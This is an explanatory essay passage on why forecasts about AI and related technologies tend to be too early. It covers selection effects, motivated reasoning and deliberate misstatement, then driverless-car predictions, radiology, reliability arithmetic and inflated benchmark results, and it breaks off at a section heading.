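| 2 | 0.56 | 18% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 29% | 66% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 42% | 101% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 59% | 152% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 75% | 207% |

The example exaggerates the winner's curse if some companies really are faster than others, because a low estimate then partly reflects a faster company. If the companies' true times also vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the winner of five typically overruns by 28% instead of 42%.

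Either figure is large enough to matter beside the average software overrun of about 30%. The curse also fits Jørgensen's finding that underestimation is concentrated in competitive bidding. Jørgensen (2007) adds in *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* that overconfidence makes the problem worse, because developers allow too little margin for a plan that was already too short. He later advised clients to choose more by competence and less by price.

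A bidder who understands the winner's curse can't easily avoid it. If all five companies added 42% to their estimates, the same company would still win and, on average, would finish on time. But if only one company did this, it would win about one contract in thirty instead of one in five.

The same thing can happen inside an AI company. An executive asks five teams, each working on a different route to the same ability, when they expect to succeed, and announces the earliest date. A new ability is harder to estimate than ordinary software, so the standard deviation might well be 0.6. If it is, and all the routes would take equally long, the work will typically take twice as long as announced, even though no engineer was biased and the executive repeated a sincere estimate. For most of the dates company leaders have recently given, the actual wait was one to three times as long as forecast.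 Selection alone could produce delays of that size, but outsiders would need the other teams' estimates to know whether it did.

### Who enters the field, and who founds companies

People also select themselves into AI research. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* starts from the idea that a person's view of AI depends partly on knowledge and partly on other things, such as temperament. People who expect fast progress have more reason to enter the field, and researchers who think human-level AI is near have more reason to work on AGI. So AI researchers will probably give earlier dates than randomly chosen people with the same knowledge of AI would, and AGI researchers earlier dates still.

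AI Impacts estimates that the bias is at most about as large as the gaps between the groups' forecasts, which are roughly two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. Part of each gap could come from excessive pessimism among the people who stayed out, but AI Impacts attributes most of it to excessive optimism in the smaller group. For example, suppose that 100 well-informed people would be right on average, and that the ten who go into AI expect human-level AI 20 years sooner than the other 90 do. Then the ten are 18 years too early and the 90 are two years too late, since 10 × 18 = 90 × 2.

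These optimists also supply most of the forecasts. Of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80% were of AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those were of AGI researchers. Averaging the surveys therefore gives an earlier date than a balanced sample would.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that the 100 people would be right on average. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI test scores rose faster than either the domain experts or the superforecasters expected, and the experts' forecasts were closer. If nearly everyone expects too little progress, a field that attracts optimists will forecast better than one that does not. AI Impacts also accepts that expertise could explain the gaps. Its argument covers only forecasts based on personal judgement, since two people who extend the same trend by the same rule will get the same date, whatever their temperaments.

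Founders are selected more strictly, because most people who think an idea will take too long never start a company. Suppose 100 engineers are considering a product that would take any of them five years to build. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, and each has enough savings for three years. Only those who expect to finish within three years will start, which is about 15 of the 100. The typical founder among them expects to need 2.3 years, so the delay ratio is about 2.2. Investors who meet only these 15 will conclude that engineers are far too optimistic, because they don't hear the later dates that the other 85 gave.

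### Whose forecasts the public hears

A journalist who asks twenty researchers for a date and prints the earliest is selecting in the same way as a client who picks the lowest of twenty bids. If the researchers' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.6, the printed waiting time will be about a third of the typical estimate. Few journalists work this way, but they do choose whom to call and what to put in the headline.

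In *Promises are cheap*, Marcus accuses the media of giving space to predictions from people who stand to gain from them. He was specifically criticizing the Financial Times, which had published forecasts by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division. Marcus wants such articles to mention the speaker's conflicts of interest and past record, and to include independent opinions. This context would help readers even if the forecast proved right.

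But editors also like striking denials, such as Marcus's own mistaken dismissal of Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics. If newspapers print the earliest dates beside the firmest denials, readers will overestimate how much researchers disagree, though the average of the published views won't necessarily be biased. Evidence that people give earlier dates in public statements than in surveys suggests that public claims still lean toward optimism, at least for human-level AI.

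### Coming to believe one's own pitch

Selection can push public claims upward even when speakers are honest, but many speakers also have a reason to exaggerate. Marcus attributes Tesla's share price, at nearly 400 times earnings, to Musk's skill at hype, and thinks other executives have learned from him. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, describes a similar incentive for researchers, who can face a "novelty trap" when money is plentiful but funders expect quick results. This rewards people who exaggerate how fast and how original their work is and say less about whether it is safe and reliable.

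Someone with a reason to exaggerate may come to believe the exaggeration. Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for thinking that leans towards a conclusion the person wants to reach. It often involves checking unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones. Suppose an engineer runs a model on a task twenty times and gets ten successes and ten failures, but faults in the test have made four of each invalid. Disappointed by the failures, the engineer looks into them and correctly discards four, but doesn't check the successes. Without making a false statement at any step, the engineer arrives at a success rate of ten in sixteen, or 63%, when checking every run would have given six in twelve, or 50%.

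The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to persuade others, because a sincere speaker shows no signs of lying and need not feel like a liar. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested this in Munich in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2017; revised journal version 2019). They gave 288 people, in groups of four, a ten-minute intelligence test. They then told half of the participants that others would later interview them, and that they could earn 15 euros by convincing an interviewer they had finished in the top two of their group. Before the interviews, everyone privately stated the probability that they were in the top two, under payment rules that made an honest answer the most profitable.

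Half of the participants must be in the top two, so accurate answers would average 50%. Participants who didn't know about the interviews averaged 57.8%, and those who expected to persuade someone averaged 62.0%. The difference of 4.2 points only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), but in a second experiment with 400 people the averages were 54.4% and 60.8%, a larger difference. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same tendency in a separate experiment. Their participants also searched for information about their performance in ways that made good news more likely.

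Confidence helped candidates in the interviews. Schwardmann and van der Weele had given each participant a hint about the result that was right only three times in four, so luck made some people more confident than others who had done equally well. Each candidate could say only one sentence, which stated a probability of being in the top two. For every extra point of private confidence that came from the hint, interviewers rated the candidate about 0.3 points more likely to have succeeded. The researchers also gave some interviewers a three-minute lesson in spotting lies, but the results were too lopsided to show whether it protected them.

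Most candidates also exaggerated knowingly. After the hint, their private estimates averaged 58%, but the researchers' regression implies that they claimed about 74% on average in the interviews. The true average was 50%, so roughly 8 points were sincere overconfidence and 16 were deliberate exaggeration. An AI executive's publicly forecast date could easily include both kinds of error.

The candidates were judging their performance on an intelligence test they had just taken, which is very different from forecasting a technology. The prospect of persuading someone also raised their private estimates by only a few points, far too little to explain a delay ratio of 8. Founders have much more at stake and may repeat a pitch for years, but nobody has shown that the effect grows accordingly. Schwardmann and van der Weele cite research in which people became more confident after becoming self-employed,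 an effect separate from the tendency of overconfident people to start businesses. They also found that socially dominant participants were more confident to begin with and reacted less to news of the interviews, so an executive of that kind might give the same optimistic date without an audience.

### Deliberate misstatement

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, uses the term "strategic misrepresentation" for deliberately understating a project's costs and overstating its benefits. He argues that planners do this because they are competing for approval and money and expect an honest forecast to lose. He distinguishes it from optimism bias, in which planners believe their own numbers. Part of his evidence for deception is that cost forecasts for public works have erred in the same direction for decades. He reasons that honest planners would have learned from their mistakes.

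The winner's curse weakens that argument. If governments tend to approve the projects that look cheapest, the approved projects will keep overrunning even if every planner is honest and right on average. Proving dishonesty therefore requires records of what the forecasters believed, in addition to persistent overruns.

Investigators can sometimes obtain such records, and American authorities have brought several cases over false claims about AI. One concerned Kubient, a digital advertising company with a fraud-detection tool called KAI. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that Kubient misled investors when it first sold shares to the public. Kubient claimed in its offering documents that KAI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products, but the SEC alleged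 that the company had analysed no actual data. Federal prosecutors separately charged the former chief executive, who pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

The penalty was much lighter in a case against Air AI. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the startup used deceptive claims about business growth, potential earnings and refunds to take millions of dollars from entrepreneurs and small businesses. CFO Dive reports that the settlement included an $18 million judgment, but the commission suspended most of it because the company and its operators could not pay. The operators will pay $50,000, less than 0.3% of the total.

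Kubient's statements described what its product had already done, so the company's records could contradict them. A forecast is much harder to prosecute, because the speaker can claim to have believed it or call it an aspiration, as Tesla's lawyers did. Enforcement cases prove that some people lie about AI, but they therefore can't be used to estimate how many missed forecasts were dishonest.

### What hype costs, and who pays

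Technology executives can face consequences for their promises, although Marcus writes that they face none. Tesla's customers have kept the company in court since 2022, and Redwood Research publicly scored Amodei's prediction about code within weeks of its deadline. An engineer who gives the same manager a new date every month has even more to lose, because the manager will soon learn to discount the dates. A founder who needs to persuade an investor only once has less reason to be careful.

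Much of the damage from overstated claims also falls on other people. The loss of American funding for machine translation, for example, hurt researchers who had never promised anything. Thais describes a similar backlash over driverless cars. Musk called self-driving almost a solved problem in 2015, and Jensen Huang said in 2017 that the vision could be realised "right now". By 2022, a critic had concluded that self-driving cars were "going nowhere". Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so the backlash also led to a bad forecast. Concern for reputation will restrain hype less than it should if the optimist gets the investment while the whole field shares the loss of trust.

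Companies sometimes have a motive to understate, too. A supplier that must compensate a customer for late delivery has a reason to quote a later date, and a company that fears regulation may play down how capable its next system will be. Incentives can differ by audience, so a forecaster has to identify the one that applies to a particular audience before judging which way it pushes.

### The certainty trough

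The people closest to a technology can be less confident in it than people further away. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie made this point in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. Engineers who produced the figures for a missile's accuracy knew how many assumptions lay behind them. People who were committed to the missile programme but only used the figures had far fewer doubts. Outsiders who distrusted the programme or favoured a rival weapon, such as the manned bomber, also had strong doubts. MacKenzie called the middle group's low uncertainty the certainty trough, after the dip it makes in a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work.

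The researchers who train a model at an AI company know which runs failed and which results they could not repeat, while sales managers, investors and chief executives mostly see what worked. If MacKenzie's pattern holds, the firmest claims will come from this second group, who are committed to the technology but do not build it, and a listener can learn more by asking the researchers.

Evidence from AI only loosely supports this. Before METR's 2025 trial, outside experts expected AI to save more time than the participating programmers did. In the forecasts that AI Impacts analysed, futurists were slightly more optimistic than AGI researchers, but the sample included only six futurists. Both comparisons measure how much people expected rather than how sure they were, and a researcher can predict an early date while being very uncertain about it. MacKenzie sketched his pattern from one history,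 without a measured scale for people's distance from the work or their doubt about it. The pattern is a good reason to ask what work a speaker does, but forecasters cannot derive a correction factor from it.

### What Anthropic's staff expect that the public does not

The people closest to the work may also be more optimistic because they know more. In August 2026, Anthropic put largely the same questions to its own employees and to American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

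Some of the gap may come from who answered and how. According to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, 1,334 employees from all departments took part, and the survey company Morning Consult collected answers from 10,980 adults. The employees were only about a quarter of Anthropic's workforce, and many do not build models. The adults could answer "don't know", which 12–21% did, depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. If they had counted them as not expecting the discovery, the public figure would have been between 31% and 34%. The employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

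The 91% is also a share of people, not a probability. If every employee thought there was a 60% chance of such a discovery by 2030, nearly all of them might reasonably answer yes while still seeing a 40% chance of being wrong.

Even so, a 52-point gap is too large for the wording to explain. Optimists may be more likely to join Anthropic. Employees have a financial and personal interest in AI's success, and many spend their days persuading others that it will succeed. They also have better information. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* points out that they have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before release. Selection, motivated reasoning and inside knowledge would each make the staff more optimistic than the public.

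Bayes' rule shows why the gap therefore settles so little:

odds of bias over knowledge, after seeing the gap = odds before × (probability of the gap if the staff are biased ÷ probability of the gap if they know more).

If a large gap is about equally likely under both explanations, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. The survey should therefore leave readers about as suspicious of bias as they were before, whether they started out suspecting it or trusting the staff.

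The two groups in the survey largely agreed about what AI could already do. About a quarter of each thought that current systems could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* takes this as a sign that privileged access cannot explain the gap in their forecasts, because access should have affected judgements of the present as well. This counts against the simplest version of the inside-knowledge explanation, but employees might have answered about publicly available models while basing their expectations for 2030 on unreleased ones or on how quickly each model had improved on the last. The agreement also counts against the simplest version of bias, since staff who exaggerated everything would have exaggerated the present too.

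Experience with AI seems to account for part of the difference. American workers in general expected AI to be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, compared with 40% for workers in computing, engineering and science who regularly used it, and 75% for Anthropic's staff. Regular use in a technical job is therefore associated with about a quarter of the gap between American workers in general and Anthropic's staff. Using AI may teach people what it can do, or people who already expect a lot from it may use it more.

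The public also expects a lot from AI, so its answers are not a neutral standard either. When Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers into an economic model, the median for American adults implied growth of 5.4% in 2030, more than twice the previous year's 2.2%. The staff's answers implied 17.1%. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in late September, the share of adults expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%. Although mathematics has no Nobel Prize, AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem that month makes the staff's expectation of such a discovery easier to defend.

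Only results can show whether the staff's optimism comes from bias or knowledge, and one question can be checked as early as 2027. Nine in ten of the staff expected AI to be able to carry out a scientific study by itself by then, compared with 38% of the adults. If it can't, inside knowledge will be a poor explanation of the staff's optimism on that question. Success would mean the public was too cautious, though the staff could still be wrong about 2030.

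## Why a working demonstration is not yet a dependable product

Even if an AI system carries out a scientific study by itself in 2027, a laboratory that wants to rely on it will still need to know how often it fails, and in which kinds of study. A demonstration shows that a system has succeeded at least once in conditions its developers chose, but users need a product that rarely fails in the conditions they choose. Developers have often taken longer than they expected to turn a demonstration into a dependable product, and driverless cars are the best-documented case.

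### The arithmetic of rare failures

A single success is weak evidence of reliability. At the usual 95% confidence, one flawless run rules out only success rates below 5%. The evidence is weaker still if developers try many times and show the public their best attempt. A system that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in twenty tries (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88).

Long tasks are harder because errors accumulate. If a system gets each step right with probability p, makes its errors independently and cannot repair them, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. To complete 99% of such tasks, it would have to make a hundredth as many errors, getting 99.99% of steps right.

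Real systems may not meet these assumptions. A system that notices and repairs nine out of ten errors would complete about 90% of the tasks instead of 37%. Errors can also cluster. In the extreme case, a system gets every step right in 99 tasks and every step wrong in the hundredth, so its success rate is 99% for both steps and tasks. Developers can't work out the success rate for tasks from the success rate per step, so they have to test whole tasks.

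Proving that failures are rare takes many trials. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below f needs this chance to be no more than 5%, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 ÷ f.

To show with 95% confidence that a program's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in all. The trials also have to resemble ordinary use, and results for one version of the software may not hold for the next.

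A recent claim by Tesla shows how much driving this can take. In July 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI, said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a supervisor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the formula, Tesla could be 95% confident of less than one notable incident per 127,000 miles. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, estimates that human drivers have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles on the kinds of streets it uses in Austin. At that rate, people driving 380,000 miles would have about 1.2 injury crashes on average, and none 29% of the time. So even if "notable" covers every injury, Tesla's cars could be much safer than human drivers or no safer. Serious injuries are rarer, and Tesla would need almost 18 million miles without one to show that its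 cars did better.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, calls the slow improvement of reliability a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Each additional nine cuts failures tenfold and, by Karpathy's rule of thumb, takes about as much work as the one before.

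Suppose a team takes two years to build a system that works 90% of the time. If its progress continued in a straight line, the system would reach 100% in under three months. But if customers need 99.999%, Karpathy's rule implies another eight years, two for each of the four additional nines. Few engineers would trust the straight line completely, but anyone who gives it some weight will forecast too early a date.

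The rule comes from one engineer's experience, and nobody has measured it. Karpathy wasn't sure whether his team had gained two nines or three in five years, so each nine could have taken 20 to 30 months on average. He also didn't say whether he was counting miles, trips or something else. A car that fails once every 100 miles succeeds on 99% of miles but only about 90% of ten-mile trips. It needs the same number of further tenfold cuts in its failure rate either way, but companies that count differently can't compare their nines.

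Later nines may also take more work than earlier ones, because failures become rarer. Testers see a failure about once every 100 trials at 99% reliability, but only about once every 10,000 at 99.99%. A growing fleet can make up for this by producing more trials, and a better method might add several nines at once. The rule is most useful as a warning that a system close to 100% reliability can still need a lot of work.

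### What the builders of driverless cars predicted

Karpathy learned this partly from his own mistake. In about 2014, a friend at Google's self-driving project took him for a drive around Palo Alto. The car made no errors, and he thought the technology was very close. Six years later, the project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix.

Others at Google predicted when driverless cars would arrive. In September 2012, at the signing of a California law on the cars, co-founder Sergey Brin said people could "count on one hand the number of years" before ordinary people would experience the technology, according to eTeknix's *Robot Cars Will Fill the Roads Within 5 Years Says Google Co-Founder*. Naughton (2012), in *Google’s self-guided car isn’t just about automobiles*, wrote that Google intended to bring the cars to market in five years. Nextgov's *Google's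 biggest innovation, according to Google, is its robot cars* (2012) reported a prediction of robot cars "for everyone" within the same period.

The delay ratio depends on which report of Brin's claim is used. The claim in his own words has a ratio of about 1.6, because ordinary people could take a driverless ride in Phoenix in 2020. Nextgov's version has a ratio of at least 2.8, because driverless cars for everyone have still not arrived.

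In March 2015 Chris Urmson, the engineer in charge of Google's self-driving car project, said that his 11-year-old son was due to take a driving test in four and a half years, and that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen" (BBC's *TED 2015* (2015)). When a reporter asked that October when people would be able to buy a self-driving car, Urmson repeated this goal. Fortune (2015) treated it as a four-year forecast and reported that most car executives thought a commercial autonomous car was at least a decade away. Those executives had a reason to play down a rival's technology, but their estimate was more accurate.

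Waymo's taxis reached Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters, in June 2025, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. The table uses that date for Urmson's goal. The other Waymo dates come from a 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. A Level 5 car can drive itself in all conditions.

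| Speaker | Claim | Outcome | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, September 2012 | Ordinary people will experience driverless cars within five years | Waymo opened its Phoenix service in 2020 | about 1.6 |
| Urmson, March 2015 | Goal: his son will not take a driving test in four and a half years | Waymo reached Mountain View in June 2025 | about 2.3 |
| Musk, October 2015 | Tesla will have a fully autonomous car in about three years | Rides without a safety monitor from January 2026, in limited areas | about 3.4, or at least 3.7 if the car must drive anywhere |
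| Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020 | Has not happened | at least 4.5 |
| Urmson, 2019 | Robot cars in a handful of American cities in five to ten years | Waymo was in four cities by the end of 2024 | about 0.7 against the middle of his range |
| Musk, July 2020 | Basic functions for Level 5 complete that year | No Level 5 car exists | at least 13 |

The last ratio is so high partly because Musk gave himself less than six months. Two of his other claims are about much the same achievement, so they are not independent evidence of bias. The record, like that of early AI forecasts, also overrepresents memorable misses.

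Urmson's 2019 forecast is the exception. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, which summarises an interview in Slate, reports that he expected a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years, but did not expect driverless cars everywhere for 30 to 50 years. By then he had left Google and was running Aurora, another self-driving company, so he still had a commercial reason to be optimistic, but he had seen four more years of slow progress.

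Musk's forecast for self-driving cars was too early even though he understood the reliability problem. In May 2017 he explained that a car that worked 99.9% of the time was not good enough, because nobody would sleep in a car that crashed once in a thousand trips. He expected drivers to be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years, but in late 2026 Tesla's customers still have to watch the road.

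### The 2016 video

In the same year that Musk forecast the coast-to-coast drive, Tesla published a video of a Model X driving through streets, along a highway and into a parking lot. The man in the driver's seat never touched the wheel, and a caption said he was there only for legal reasons. Musk wrote on Twitter that the car had needed "no human input at all", according to Fortune (2023).

In a July 2022 deposition for a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Elluswamy, then Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described how the company had made the video. *Tesla engineer testifies that 2016 video promoting self-driving was faked* reports that Tesla had used 3D mapping on a predetermined route. Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023) adds that the video showed abilities the system did not have, such as stopping at a red light. Elluswamy defended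 the video, saying that Tesla had meant to show what was possible rather than "accurately portray what was available for customers in 2016" (Newser's *Engineer Says Tesla Self-Driving Video Was Staged*, 2023).

A demonstration can legitimately use a prepared map if the product will have one too. But this car was using technology that Tesla had not deployed, so buyers would have learned little about their own cars even from a perfect drive. Elluswamy defended the demonstration as a forecast, but that defence does not fit the caption, which described what the car was doing at that moment.

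### Where Waymo and Tesla stand in late 2026

Waymo has a working product on city streets. It was giving 500,000 rides a week in May 2026 and aimed to reach a million by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). By the end of June, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. By the company's own analysis, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is 82% (about three quarters of a nine) below the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

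The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently reached a similar result using about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The reduction in reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers' rate.

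Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. The company had wanted to drive on freeways since the project began in 2009, and its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, paused them in May 2026 after cars drove into construction sites, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

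On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo says the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. But the regulator noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

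A fleet can have a low average crash rate despite failures like these, because construction zones make up a small part of all driving. The failures also may not be independent. If one person misreads a road closure, the next may well read it correctly, but cars running the same software can all make the same mistake, as three did near Burlingame. Users and regulators therefore need failure rates for particular conditions as well as the average.

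Tesla is at an earlier stage. It had driven nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by the end of September 2026, less than 1% of Waymo's June total. Its robotaxis mostly avoided highways, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). On 17 November it had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas, 186 more than Waymo, though registered cars may not be carrying riders, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Marcus writes that Musk eventually moved his forecast of a million robotaxis from 2020 to 2026, and the Texas fleet is about 0.15% of that number.

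Tesla's crash record is hard to interpret. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs counted nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, all with a safety monitor in the car. That is one per 55,000 miles, compared with roughly one per 200,000 for human drivers after allowing for unreported crashes. But driverless car companies have to report bumps that a human driver might ignore. In the older data that IIHS examined, only 22% of the crashes were serious enough for a person to have reported them. If that share held for Tesla, two of the nine crashes would be that serious, or one per 250,000 miles. The true share is probably higher because the reporting rules changed in 2025. The monitors may also have prevented other crashes.

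Tesla now says that customers' own cars may be able to drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027, but only inside its robotaxi zones. This claim is easier to meet and to check than a claim of full autonomy because it is much narrower.

### Radiologists and the task of reading scans

Even dependable software may do only part of a job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The New Republic also quotes his qualification, "It might be 10 years", which critics often leave out. Hinton's prediction was about the task of reading images, but when he advised that radiologists no longer be trained, he treated that task as the whole job.

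The software did improve. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported on a Swedish randomised trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and they did not raise more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Interim results showed that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

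The trial tested radiologists using AI, so it does not show that AI would do better alone. Breast screening is also a favourable case for AI, because radiologists ask the same question about millions of similar images. Gans, an economist who heard Hinton make the prediction, writes that AI has done well in the minority of cases where researchers had clean data and worked on detecting a particular problem. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Knowable Magazine that software with a better average record than people would still make some mistakes that people would not. After ten years, Hinton's claim about the task looks true for some kinds of scan but premature for radiology as a whole.

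His advice about training was further off. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and there is a shortage, according to Fortune (2026). Hospitals took an average of 130 days to fill each of more than 4,000 open posts. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

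Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly when he predicted that AI would replace radiologists. He had meant only image analysis, he said, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). In a June 2026 interview, quoted by Townhall (2026), he said that demand for health care is elastic, so hospitals perform more scans when AI makes them cheaper and quicker to read. He also admitted that he had known too little about radiologists' work. He had based his idea of it on a former student who disliked dealing with people and had found a job that consisted only of interpreting scans.

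The 2026 account is more useful because it explains why the advice failed. Even if Hinton had been right about images, hospitals would still have needed people for the rest of the work. To see how the two mistakes combine, take an invented example in which reading scans takes 60% of radiologists' time and AI halves that time. The same number of patients then needs 30% less of the radiologists' time. If the number of patients rises by 43%, hospitals need about as many radiologists as before, since 0.70 × 1.43 ≈ 1.

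Demand has grown on a similar scale. Marit Health cites a study of 167 American practices where imaging examinations rose 31% between early 2018 and early 2024. This does not confirm that cheaper reading caused the growth. The radiologists who spoke with CNN pointed to an ageing population and the use of imaging in diagnosis, which would have increased demand without any AI. Hinton's explanation may therefore be more accurate for the next ten years than for the past ten.

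Forecasts like this can also do harm before anyone can check whether they were right. The physician who wrote the New Republic article knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. If many students did the same, the forecast contributed to the present shortage.

### When unreliable software is good enough

Some software can spread long before it is reliable, because its errors do little harm and users can find them quickly. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to write a piece of code, but only five to ask an AI for it and check the result. If the AI succeeds half the time, and the programmer writes the code by hand whenever it fails, the task takes an average of 5 + 0.5 × 60 = 35 minutes. The tool saves time on average as long as it succeeds more than about 8% of the time (5 ÷ 60).

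The result changes if errors get past the check. If the programmer misses 1% of the failures and each takes 100 hours to fix, the missed failures add 0.5 × 0.01 × 100 hours = 30 minutes to the average. The tool then wastes more time than it saves. Passengers in a driverless taxi can't check a turn before the car makes it, so a taxi with the same success rate would be useless. Checking can also take longer than users expect, which may partly explain why AI slowed down the programmers in METR's 2025 trial.

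Coding agents did spread quickly, as the figures for Anthropic's code show, and Karpathy's judgement of them changed within months. In October 2025 he told Patel that agents could not yet work like an employee or an intern, and that fixing their faults would take about a decade. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him as saying in 2026 that things had "changed fundamentally" as of December, and that he could not remember when he had last corrected the system. The developer Willison (2026) puts the turning point in November 2025.

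Anyone who had applied the march of nines to coding help would have underestimated how fast it would spread. Karpathy's estimate of a decade was for a system that could do an employee's whole job, so his later experience does not refute it. That experience also does not measure reliability, because as users come to trust a system more, they become less likely to notice its mistakes.

Karpathy distinguishes casual programming, where a failure does little harm, from production code, where a mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel objected that driverless car companies had spent much of their time teaching cars to interpret what they saw, while new agents get a similar understanding from existing language models. Karpathy was not convinced that the models provide so much, though he agreed that software is far easier to change than anything physical. Producing code faster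 also makes rare errors more frequent. If one AI-written change in 10,000 contains a serious fault, a company that merges 1,000 such changes a day will add one every ten days on average.

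## How developers' own test results compare with outside tests

A test with hundreds of cases is better evidence than a demonstration because it also counts failures. But developers usually run the first tests of their own systems, and they choose the cases, the scoring rule and the number of attempts. Those choices can raise a score well above what users will get, even if the developers are honest. A forecaster who starts from such a score may underestimate how much work is left.

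### How an honest test can flatter a system

Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a program, each of which would get 70% of cases right in the long run. The team tests them all on the same 100 cases and keeps the version with the highest score. If the versions' errors are independent, that score will average about 79% by luck, and the program will drop back to 70% on new cases. This is another example of the winner's curse, with test scores in place of bids. A larger test reduces the inflation, and with 10,000 cases the best version would score about 71%. Testing the chosen version on a second, unused set of cases removes the inflation. Some developers also cheat. Thais cites the Chinese technology company Baidu, which cheated on a well-known image-recognition benchmark and wanted to use the result in its marketing.

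Leakage gives a system information it would not have in real use. For example, a program trained on one scan of a patient may recognise that patient in a second scan used for testing, and score well without learning much about the disease. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 scientific fields. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, covered 648 papers in 30 fields.

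These totals do not measure how common leakage is, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. Within single reviews, the share of faulty papers ranged from 18 of 122 in neuroimaging to all 17 in satellite imaging. Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalyzed four papers in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, which let information pass between them. After correcting the errors, Kapoor and Narayanan found that the complex models were not substantially better in any of the four. They do not accuse the researchers of carelessness, and Narayanan says he has made several such errors himself.

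Test cases can also differ from the ones users will meet. Thais gives the example of a tool trained on medical images from one hospital, which may not work at another. Even when the test cases match real use, developers can often choose between several defensible measures of success, and some will make the system look much better than others.

### The Epic sepsis model

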